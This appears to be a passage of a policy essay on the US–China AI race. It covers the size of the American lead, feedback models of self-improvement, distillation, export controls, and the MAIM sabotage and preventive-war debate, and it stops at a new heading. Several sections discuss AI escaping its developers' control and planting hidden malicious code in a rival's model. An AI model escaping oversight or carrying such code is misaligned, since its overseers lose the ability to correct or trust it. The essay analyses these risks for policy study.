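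Stanford's conclusion that the gap between the two countries has "effectively closed" is too strong for the question of whether one could dominate the other. The 2.7% means little because the rating's zero point is arbitrary. Under the usual chess rating formula, a 39-point advantage means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. But voters mostly judge answers to everyday questions, and a model that can carry out a month of research may not answer those noticeably better. Stanford also mentions an analysis by Singh and colleagues, who suspect that a high rating partly reflects adaptation to the Arena itself.

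Bloomberg Businessweek's comparison, published in Spanish as El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), has a similar limitation. Its reporters think China is closing the gap fast and say that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, practically equalled Anthropic's most advanced model. They had seven models build a website for a fictional coffee shop, but most of the sites worked perfectly, so the test cannot show which model is the most capable. The job was much cheaper with Kimi K3, at $11.91, than with Anthropic's Fable 5, at $48.99.

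American models have a larger lead on harder tests. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer exercises of that length, and it warns against using these results to draw conclusions about skills other than hacking. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it beat GLM-5.2 but could not manage the hardest levels of a test built on real flaws in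 the Chrome browser.

A lag in months can hide how far the leader has moved, because it is counted from when the leader stood where the follower stands now. A sudden jump by the leader therefore hardly changes the lag at first. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on an index of general ability, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. By then the best closed model had reached 60. In Epoch's open-weight figures, the lag is only four months, but the gap is 8 points on the ECI. Epoch AI calculates that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points takes almost seven months to cover. The longer figure is the better estimate of how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier.

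Other errors probably make the lead look smaller than it is. Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's figure of seven for this reason. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and finds that the public ones understate the open-weight gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may exist only because outside companies that host open models sometimes run them badly.

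The American lead in late 2026 is probably between four and nine months, and larger for long, difficult work. It may be growing. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could be as long as nine months, up from an estimate of three to six in September. It also reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, compared with 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks, so these scores aren't directly comparable with older ones.

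### When a lead grows by itself

Months are also a poor guide to advantage once AI helps to build AI. Let *A* stand for a developer's capability, measured by something like how fast its systems do AI research, and suppose that it grows as

dA/dt = cA^r

Here *c* is a constant and *r* is the strength of the feedback, meaning how much better AI speeds up its own improvement. Suppose also that a follower with capability *F* retraces the leader's path a fixed time τ later. Solving the equation gives three cases:

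- If r = 1, growth is exponential and A/F = e^(cτ). The ratio never changes.
- If r < 1, then (A/F)^(1−r) = 1 + (1−r)cτ / F^(1−r). The last term shrinks as the follower improves, so the ratio falls towards 1.
- If r > 1, then (F/A)^(r−1) = 1 − (r−1)cτF^(r−1). The right-hand side falls to zero as the follower improves, so the ratio grows without limit.

The advantage a leader gets from staying one year ahead of a follower depends heavily on r. With r = 0.5 and c = 2, a leader that starts from zero is four times as capable as the follower after two years but only 1.2 times as capable after ten. With r = 2, the leader's capability becomes infinite at a definite date. The leader is 1.5 times as capable as the follower two years before that date, three times as capable six months before it, and 11 times as capable five weeks before it. In reality, chips, electricity and the time that experiments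 take would limit capability before it became infinite. But the leader might gain an enormous advantage before reaching those limits, even with a lead of only one year.

A steady lag, such as the average of seven months since 2023, is therefore no evidence about *r*. The shape of the frontier's growth provides a little evidence. If an ECI score behaves like the logarithm of research ability, a straight line means *r* = 1, and if it measures that ability directly, a straight line means *r* = 0. The past two years' growth doesn't imply a widening ratio in either case. Developers were also adding chips and researchers throughout, so feedback can account for only part of the growth. That may change when AI does most of the research.

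Alex Amadori of ControlAI and his colleagues model what superpowers and middle powers would do if countries reached no agreement to prevent dangerous AI development. They expect that once AI has automated most of the bottlenecks in AI research, whoever has the best AI will also improve fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow until it is decisive. The leader may still not benefit, because a rival superpower that expects to lose permanently may attack first, and an AI powerful enough to dominate the world may escape control. Middle powers can do little except ally with a superpower and hope that it wins, keeps control of its AI, avoids a great war, and treats them well afterwards, when they could no longer resist it.

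In terms of the equation, this model requires either *r* above 1 or a leader whose *c* stays higher than everyone else's. It also requires that rivals be unable to copy the leader's work. Amadori and colleagues justify this by assuming that states would protect their AI projects as closely as other national secrets. Finally, AI must become able to automate research. If progress stalls before then, they think the outcome depends on too many factors to predict as confidently.

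### How leaks hold a lead down

So far, Chinese developers have learned a great deal from American ones. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. They train on the outputs of American models and can use methods that others have already paid to discover. Training data and practice environments that are expensive when new cost much less a few months later. Chinese developers also benefit from published research, gossip and theft.

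A simple addition to the equation shows why this matters. Let r = 1, let the leader and the follower have growth rates *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>F</sub>, and let the follower also absorb a fraction *k* of the gap each month:

dF/dt = c<sub>F</sub>F + k(A − F)

The ratio A/F then settles at 1 + (c<sub>A</sub> − c<sub>F</sub>)/k. Suppose the leader doubles its capability every four months, and the follower would need eight months on its own but absorbs about 9% of the gap each month. The ratio settles at 2, which is a lead of four months. The follower's capability then grows at the same rate as the leader's, although its own research is half as fast. If better security halves the leakage, the ratio rises to 3 and the lead to a little over six months.

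Now suppose that the leader slows down, so that it too needs eight months to double its capability. The follower was doubling every four months only because it had so much to copy, so it also slows as the gap shrinks. A year later, the leader is still 1.2 times as capable, whereas a follower that kept its old pace would have caught up after eight months. Nobody has measured *k*, and a real follower might respond to the leader's slowdown by investing more. Still, rivals who depend on the leader cannot simply keep up their old pace without it.

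ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion from estimates by IFP. American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP would expect this to produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past. It estimates that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves roughly the gap that Epoch observes. ChinaTalk infers that the United States could slow down on its own and lose less of its lead than most people assume. The 6.5-month estimate rests on limited evidence, including experiments that the Chinese company DeepSeek ran on its own R1 model. The match with the observed gap gives the estimate some support, but not much, because differences in talent or efficiency could also explain part of the reduction.

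Leakage helps a follower much less when *r* is well above 1. If the leader's growth keeps speeding up, a follower that absorbs a constant share of the gap each month still falls further behind. Stealing a finished model, by contrast, brings the follower level immediately. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. Most observers place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and the companies are unlikely to reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. A thief would still need skilled people and enough chips to run and improve the stolen model, or it would eventually start to fall behind again.

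### From better AI to power

Even a lasting lead in AI may not give a developer power over its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that many advocates of racing imagine a capability threshold, where the first developer to cross it can dominate everyone still below it. They think the advantage may depend instead on the size of the lead. For example, a country with AI at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If they are right, reaching AGI a few months before rivals is worth much less than the word "race" implies.

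They also cite work by Ding and Dafoe on earlier technologies with many uses, which suggests that countries take a long time to turn such technologies into military dominance. Armies need large numbers of drones and other weapons as well as clever designs, and the robots that could speed up weapons production are improving more slowly than software. An AI lead could matter sooner if it produced new kinds of weapons or much better strategic decisions, especially if these threatened an opponent's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The leader would need to achieve this before its rivals caught up or sabotaged its work.

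The possibility of an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid recursive self-improvement, is the best reply to these doubts. In an explosion *r* exceeds 1, and a few months might separate level 30 from level 15. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen, since better AI might find ever more efficient ways to train its successors. But they argue that the faster AI improves, the more likely its developers are to lose control of it, and a state that has lost control of its AI has no strategic advantage. Dominance remains possible, but it is most likely in the same circumstances in which control is hardest, so advocates of racing cannot assume both the speed of an explosion and the safety of gradual progress.

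Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the result in a table of payoffs. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as when nobody races, so a country no longer gains by racing when its rival does not. They note that the numbers only rank the outcomes, and someone with more faith in decisive advantage could keep the value at 4. They call their own doubts about such an advantage inconclusive and suggest only a modest reduction.

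American AI companies' half-year lead in capability has coexisted with a huge lead in revenue. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, though American companies also have far more chips to serve customers with. But a lead of a few months does little to keep customers when a slightly older model is good enough and costs less. El Financiero describes a San Francisco start-up, Polsia, that cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model, although its founder would rather use Anthropic's if cost did not matter.

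### Spending the lead on safety

Amodei argues in his September essay that a leader can use its extra months for safety work and still arrive first. He thinks democracies can slow down by the length of their companies' lead over authoritarian rivals, but those rivals will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible.

Suppose again that capability doubles every four months and that the follower keeps its pace. A leader four months ahead is twice as capable as the follower, and a leader seven months ahead is about 3.4 times as capable. If the leader spends three months on safety, its lead falls to either one month, with about 1.2 times the follower's capability, or four months, with twice the follower's capability. The uncertainty about the present lead is as large as the time spent on safety. A government that believed it had a seven-month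 lead when it had four would think, after spending those three months, that it was still four months ahead when it was only one month ahead.

Three months is also not very long. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is longer than every current estimate of the lead. The 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic thinks the United States could have by 2028 would be only about that long. So unless rivals slow down too, by agreement or because they have less to copy, the present lead leaves time for a round of careful testing but not for the delay that Amodei considers useful.

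Leading companies could use their lead to slow development itself, for example by limiting computing power or the use of AI in AI research, or they could continue at full speed and wait longer before releasing each model. ChinaTalk argues that a release delay would use up almost none of the lead, since Chinese developers would have to wait just as long for new models to learn from. A delay would also give testers more time before the public gets access. But like rules on deployment alone, it would do nothing to prevent a loss of control inside the company.

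Several American companies also share the lead over China. In Stanford's March ratings, Anthropic was 8 points ahead of xAI, 9 ahead of Google and 22 ahead of OpenAI. If one company slowed down alone by three months, an American competitor would probably overtake it long before a Chinese one did. To use the national lead, the leading American companies have to slow down together, which is why Amodei's plan includes common limits and government help.

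The way a country obtains its lead affects how much the lead can improve safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a developer that doubles its speed in order to win. Each generation of models is replaced in half the time, so the developer has half as long to study it and use it for safety research. Gaining a lead this way uses up some of the time the lead was supposed to provide. They also borrow a simple picture from Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as the most capable system stays within the range that people know how to handle. Tests can warn a developer that it is about to leave that range, but the warning is useful only if the developer can stop, which a lead makes easier and the habits and fears of a race make harder.

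Those fears may be the biggest obstacle. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian thinks the implicit one is always "further". When the capability gap looks comfortable, people point to China's engineers, electricity or data instead. Qian thinks these worries are exaggerated. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power cannot replace the advanced chips it lacks. Raw data matters less now that developers rely more on specialised training material, much of which Chinese companies still buy.

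David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, drew the opposite lesson from the same lead. In a remark that 80,000 Hours quotes, he said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead", so "every month counts". Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake in the race. A government that believes this will find it hard to give up even one month for testing. Supporters of competition who rely on the safety argument should therefore say in advance how large a lead must be before they would use some of it, and what they would use it for, since a longer lead may otherwise only prolong the race.

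Judging prevention requires estimating what the leader would give up. Under a halt that bound every country, rivals could still improve until they reached the permitted limit, so the leader would gradually lose its advantage in systems below that limit. It would also give up the chance of a decisive advantage above it. If that chance is small, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect, the loss is modest. If Amadori and colleagues are right about feedback, the leader would be giving up something far more valuable, but it would also have more to fear if a rival cheated.

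### Export controls

A country can lengthen its lead by slowing its rivals rather than speeding itself up. The main American tool is export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. IFP's estimate gives a rough idea of their effect. If 16 times as much computing power gives a 13-month lead, each of the four doublings adds a little over three months, so halving China's computing power would add about three months to the American lead. Ending distillation completely would add 6.5 months, as much as cutting China's computing power to a quarter. Export controls therefore work best together with measures against copying. Even a perfect defence against distillation would produce a lead of only about 13 months at the present ratio of computing power, near the bottom of the range that Anthropic hopes for.

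Early reports suggest that tighter rules are having an effect. The US Commerce Department has made it harder for data centres elsewhere in Asia to rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models, has postponed releases because it can get less computing power, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. The spare capacity makes the Zhipu report more believable, since the chips exist and Chinese customers apparently can't use them. But the evidence comes from a few weeks of press reports, and a delayed release may have several causes.

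Defences against distillation have also improved. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be harvesting outputs. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers obtain 90 to 99% less data. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both companies are reporting on their own work, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Hiding the reasoning gives the least protection to programming ability, the skill that matters most for automating AI research, because customers must still see the code and commands a model produces and can run the code to check that it works.

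Export controls have drawbacks that grow with time. DeepSeek is trying to move from foreign chips to Huawei's, and the harder American chips are to get, the more customers Huawei will have. Anthropic's figures suggest that Huawei is too far behind to fill the gap by 2027, but they are little help in predicting the 2030s. Controls also do nothing about the chips China already has, and a growing American lead might frighten the Chinese government more than a stable one.

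Even so, export controls have one clear advantage over racing as a way to gain time, which is that they don't shorten the period American developers have to study each new generation of models. A government could tighten them while asking its own companies to slow down, which is roughly what Amodei recommends. They would also be useful under prevention, since a halt is easier to enforce when fewer people can get the chips needed to break it.

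## Deterrence, sabotage and the risk of war

A growing American lead in AI could give China's leaders a reason to attack before they fall too far behind. Supporters of continued competition rely on the threat of nuclear retaliation to protect the United States while it develops more advanced AI. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) instead uses threats of sabotage to deter any state from seeking dominance.

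These two uses undermine each other. If the threat of nuclear retaliation protected data centres completely, neither the United States nor China could credibly threaten to sabotage the other's AI projects. In practice the protection is partial. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller of RAND, a US research organisation, argues that nuclear arsenals discourage large attacks on either country's AI industry, but that attacks below some threshold would be too small or too hard to trace to bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows in advance where the threshold lies. MAIM depends on whether attacks below it can do enough damage to stop a project.

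### Nuclear retaliation under advanced AI

James Fearon, who wrote another of the five papers, expects nuclear deterrence to survive advanced AI. To escape retaliation, a state with AGI would have to destroy almost all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or intercept almost all of those the rival launched. A first strike would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores and hitting them at nearly the same time. If, for illustration, the rival has 100 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all 100 is only 37%. AI might improve the odds for each weapon, but Fearon points out that nobody can rehearse such an attack, so the attacker could not reliably know its odds.

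The rival would also adapt. It could isolate its nuclear command systems more thoroughly from outside networks, add decoys, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

Fearon illustrates the result with North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can prevail against a richer one. An AI-enriched superpower still could not conquer another nuclear state or force it to yield on its most vital interests. If he is right, fear that a rival will reach AGI first does not justify an all-out race or an attack to stop one.

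Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues the opposite, that AI could make a disarming strike possible by speeding up military research. But an attacker would still have to build the new sensors and weapons in large numbers and rely on them untested while its target adapted. Fearon therefore has the stronger case as long as AI improves familiar kinds of weapons. He refuses to reason about AI that can do anything the laws of physics allow, because no policy could protect against it. This is sensible for planning, but his argument is weaker when applied to superintelligence, which might find a method nobody has thought of.

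Even if Fearon is right, AI could make retaliation less certain without making it impossible, and states might then build and deploy more weapons in risky ways to restore their deterrent. Retaliation also cannot deter an AI system that has escaped its developers and has no cities to retaliate against. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI as a threat in its own right.

### The case for MAIM

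The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a state to fear for its survival if a rival builds superintelligence, whether or not the rival keeps control of it, and so to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Every government can foresee this, which should deter them all from trying to seize dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this situation is already emerging, and they want governments to make it more stable.

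Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, restates the prediction as three claims. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, casts the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the reasoning would apply to other rivals, and gives his own confidence in each claim:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
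2. If so, China will sabotage American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If both of these hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM restrains the United States. On the same numbers, there is about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China does serious damage and the United States does not back down. Some of those cases would stop short of war, since the United States might rebuild underground instead. On these estimates, serious sabotage is about two-thirds as likely to fail to restrain the United States as to succeed. The figures are one person's judgement, and the claims affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation.

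### From detection to repeated sabotage

A state practising MAIM must detect a threatening project, judge that it has crossed a line, disable it, and keep the response from escalating. It must also be able to repeat this when the rival rebuilds.

Detection is easiest while frontier training takes place in a few enormous data centres. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Delaney and Peter Wildeford doubt that it will stay easy, because developers may learn to spread training over many sites or hide it underground. They add that even a visible data centre does not reveal how dangerous its models are. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), written by an outside contributor to AI Frontiers, likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. A defender of the proposal, apparently one of its authors, replied beneath Wildeford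 and Delaney's article that observation is not yet a serious obstacle because security is currently so poor and frontier data centres are so few.

A spy who knows exactly what a company is building may still not know what it will lead to. China may also notice too late if capabilities jump suddenly. If they grow slowly, the United States may never get far enough ahead to be worth sabotaging. Delaney thinks growth over months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond.

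The state must then decide when a project has gone too far. The clearest red line proposed is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Proponents expect such an "intelligence recursion" to last months and to be visible enough to disrupt. Wildeford and Delaney object that a rival can approach the line in steps, each too small to justify an attack, unlike a nuclear launch, which nobody could mistake for ordinary progress. Delaney's own article includes the counterargument that vague lines can also deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is more careful than it would be if incursions went unpunished. China could also start with minor sabotage to show where its limits are.

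This reply explains how a vague line could restrain a cautious government. But it gives less reason to expect peace, because a bolder government may misjudge the line and a frightened one may see a violation where there was none. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" (quoted in Mazarr, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity for a critical moment that is very hard to recognise.

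The line must also come early enough for sabotage to work. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), gives the key assumptions behind such threats: other states can monitor for some level of AI progress and interrupt it, and interrupting it prevents smarter-than-human AI. An early line makes sabotage more likely to work, but few governments will risk a war over systems that still look harmless. Fully automated research would look more threatening, but a line drawn there might leave only months to act.

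Delaney lists ways to disable a project in increasing order of severity: cyberattacks, covert sabotage of cables and power lines, assassinations of researchers, missile strikes and nuclear attacks. He thinks China is much less likely to use the more severe ones. Rehman and his colleagues doubt the milder ones would be enough. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Companies can also rebuild data centres or move their training elsewhere.

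Defenders of MAIM can answer that a saboteur need only slow the leader down. Moving underground takes time and money, and a rival may catch up in the meantime. Delaney adds that China could hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and American commanders might then not trust the model with anything important. Such sabotage would suit MAIM because it could deny a rival the military use of its AI without a large attack. But if the developer kept using the model, it would understand the system it was running even less than before.

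MAIM relies on the target preferring a settlement to war to limit escalation. Wildeford and Delaney think fear of war could equally deter the saboteur. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Delaney replies that attacks would probably start small and leave time to negotiate. China would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return, making it easier for the United States to agree, although American politicians might still call any deal a surrender to blackmail.

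Mueller argues that limited responses are less likely because a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy a stronger rival's. A threat to retaliate in kind would not deter such a state, so the leader would have to threaten something worse. Threats of small attacks are therefore more credible, but such attacks may not stop a project, and attacks large enough to stop one might start a war. This is the most serious weakness in MAIM, and a clearer red line would not remove it.

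A successful attack only delays an AI project, and the victim has a strong incentive to rebuild somewhere safer. MAIM's defenders therefore want AI projects to stay vulnerable. The commenter beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states could keep their computing power concentrated, disclose its size and use, and not harden it against attack. A state could also threaten to attack any large underground data centre that a rival tried to build. For those who favour MAIM, Delaney suggests forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity and building data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

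The last suggestion conflicts with another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Weak security helps anyone who wants to steal a model, not only governments interested in stability. Companies would also have commercial reasons to protect themselves, whatever their government preferred.

Repeated sabotage does not necessarily lead to cooperation. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* includes a simple game in which the United States and China each choose once. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the countries sabotage each other. A one-round game poorly represents a relationship meant to last for years, and the paper's later models add repetition and pre-emptive strikes. Delaney thinks the long-term result depends on verification, because a state that cannot tell whether its rival is complying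 will be tempted to break out first.

### Restraint without an agreement

MAIM resembles prevention because it tries to stop any state from racing to superintelligence alone, but it also resembles continued competition because the rivals keep building and trying not to fall behind. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the people who proposed MAIM, supports both parts, describing MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" as well as to restrict rivals' ambitions. Beijing is unlikely to find the restraint attractive if Washington presents it as a way to stay ahead.

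Under a treaty halt, states would agree on a limit and accept it themselves, even if they also threatened to punish violators. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state decides for itself what its rivals may not do. This requires no agreement, which is an advantage while the United States and China distrust each other, but it also gives no state the right to inspect another's data centres.

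MAIM also has no exit condition. As Delaney restates the proposal, the safest path is for the United States and China to slowly increase their capabilities together under the continuing threat of sabotage. This would prevent a monopoly, but both states could still build something they could not control. In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja partly answer this objection by arguing that an intelligence recursion would gravely worry even a country's allies, since a loss of control would threaten them too. Governments that share this fear might sabotage dangerous projects however small the gap between rivals, but those that believe their own developers can manage the risk would have less reason to object when a rival does the same work at the same speed.

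Whether MAIM is better than an American race depends on the likely outcomes of each. Delaney compares a nuclear war caused by sabotage, a joint slowdown, and an American victory without sabotage. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long delay may accept some risk of war to get one, but someone who expects a nuclear war to be far worse than a badly managed race may not.

### When an attack might look worthwhile

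A government need not adopt MAIM as a doctrine to consider a preventive attack. A simple calculation shows what could tempt it. Let *q* be the chance that the attack works, *d* the chance that the rival will otherwise become dominant, and *L* the loss if it does. Let *K* be the direct cost of attacking, *e* the added chance of a major war, and *V* the loss from such a war. On these terms an attack looks worthwhile if

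q × d × L > K + e × V

The numbers below are only illustrative. *K* is 2 and *V* is 100, so a major war is as bad as a rival's dominance when *L* is also 100.

| Case | q | d | L | e | Expected loss avoided | Expected cost | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of war | 0.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 0.1 | 15 | 12 | yes |
| Higher risk of war | 0.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 0.2 | 15 | 22 | no |
| Higher risk of war, greater fear of dominance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.2 | 25 | 22 | yes |
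| Low risk of war, better-protected project | 0.3 | 0.3 | 100 | 0.1 | 9 | 12 | no |
| Low risk of war, milder dominance | 0.5 | 0.3 | 70 | 0.1 | 10.5 | 12 | no |

In the first two cases, the decision changes when the risk of war passes 13%. No intelligence agency could estimate that risk precisely enough to distinguish 10% from 20%, so two sensible advisers could disagree about whether to attack, given the same evidence. In the third case, a government that would hold back at a 20% risk may attack if it becomes more afraid of its rival.

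Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack into three approaches. A state can protect its projects, which lowers *q*. It can threaten retaliation, which raises *K* and possibly *e*. Or it can reassure its rival that American leadership would be tolerable, which lowers *L*. Protection is expensive and must cover many targets, since an attacker will choose the weakest. Threats of retaliation work poorly against covert sabotage because the state must know who attacked it. Reassurance costs less, but it would require the United States to promise not to abuse a power that nobody could later take away.

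Hardening data centres during an acute rivalry can provoke an attack. If a rival expects *q* to fall from 0.5 to 0.3 once the leader has finished hardening, the rival has a reason to attack before the work is done. A leader that intends to protect its projects should therefore do so before the rivalry becomes acute.

The calculation assumes that a state must either stop its rival by attacking or do nothing. China could instead copy or steal what American companies develop and try to use it better. Mueller thinks Beijing might be content to let the Americans win the race to AGI on those terms. In the first case, a *d* of 0.1 would reduce the expected loss avoided to 5 and make an attack pointless. An attack that only delayed the rival would also be worth less than one that stopped it for good, and the victim might respond by racing harder.

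*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, covers a wider set of variables that affect the risk of such a war. (It also circulated as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.) Burdette and Demelash too treat leaders' beliefs about what AGI can do as central to the danger. Burdette does not think war is likely, and in 2025 he, Mueller and two colleagues published "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't". Hendrycks and his co-authors, by contrast, expect states to act against projects that threaten them. The two groups disagree mainly about what governments will believe and dare to do.

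For now, most reports on Chinese official thinking support Burdette's view. Mazarr says the reports describe experts who see a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. That could change if AI began to improve much faster. The newsletter Import AI describes an awkward choice for people who advise governments, because teaching leaders how powerful AI may become could also make them more willing to attack.

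*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reasons given for racing to dominance also imply a serious risk of war. If superintelligence would give the United States a decisive military advantage, China has a strong reason to stop it, and a government that puts survival first may take great risks to do so. In the calculation above, *d* and *L* must be large for the race to be worth winning, but large values also make an attack more attractive. Advocates of racing can consistently reply that an attack would fail or that nuclear weapons would deter it, but they cannot consistently assume that China will not fear the dominance they promise.

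The attacker could also be American. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, either China or a US firm might be first to reach AGI. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend action against China's AI progress. How seriously they considered steps that could destabilise a crisis depended on how large and lasting they thought the advantage of being first would be.

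### Calming the rivalry through speed or resilience

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain approach to AGI, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, faster development would shorten this period, provided that governments could observe one another's progress. AGI could then help leaders by simulating how a rival might interpret a blockade or how a sanction might lead to escalation.

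Kreps's argument relies heavily on the assumption that governments can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. She admits that a country which is open while its rival keeps secrets may put itself at a disadvantage, and a race gives both sides more to hide. Her argument also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and speeding up would save little time while leaving less time for safety work. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objects in the same collection that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. He also expects the pace of change to make international crises more likely. Faster progress could shorten the period of uncertainty and still make a preventive attack more tempting, if a rival became convinced that it would soon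 be too late to act.

RAND's more recent proposals try to make an attack less useful, however fast AI develops. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy, inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, tries neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it down. If a country could survive a rival's breakthrough, it would have less reason to strike first. Being able to survive an attack would also make it a less attractive target.

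Mazarr proposes something similar under the name Resilient Equilibrium, adding formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He argues that MAIM reverses what made the Cold War stable. Neither superpower could gain by striking first, because the other could still retaliate, whereas MAIM makes threatening to strike first a policy. He also thinks superintelligence will arrive unevenly through many small steps, so there may never be a single moment when a rival must act or be dominated. His plan is much more convincing if he is right about this, because a country facing a sudden leap might not trust a promise, and its defences might be designed for weapons that no longer mattered.

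Neither RAND plan would stop a race that developers are losing control of. Resilience can limit the damage from an accident or an escaped system, but Frelinger and Mueller propose nothing to change the pace of development. Their advice also conflicts directly with MAIM, because making data centres harder to destroy weakens the threat of sabotage. The same protection would shield existing AI infrastructure during a halt, but it would make the halt harder to impose by force.

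## Whether a rival would race or agree to stop

Many opponents of a halt accept that superintelligence is dangerous but object that if the United States stops, China will not, so stopping would only give up the American lead. If they are right, prevention fails, because a halt has to bind every leading developer. But continued competition loses much of its justification if they are wrong, because the United States would be taking a grave risk to beat a country that was willing to stop.

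The objection can mean two things. China's leaders might prefer to race even if they were certain the United States had stopped, in which case no American promise could change their minds. Or they might prefer that both countries stop, but race because they expect the United States to continue. A believable American promise to stop could then end the race. Chinese officials can ask which of these is true of the United States.

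### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

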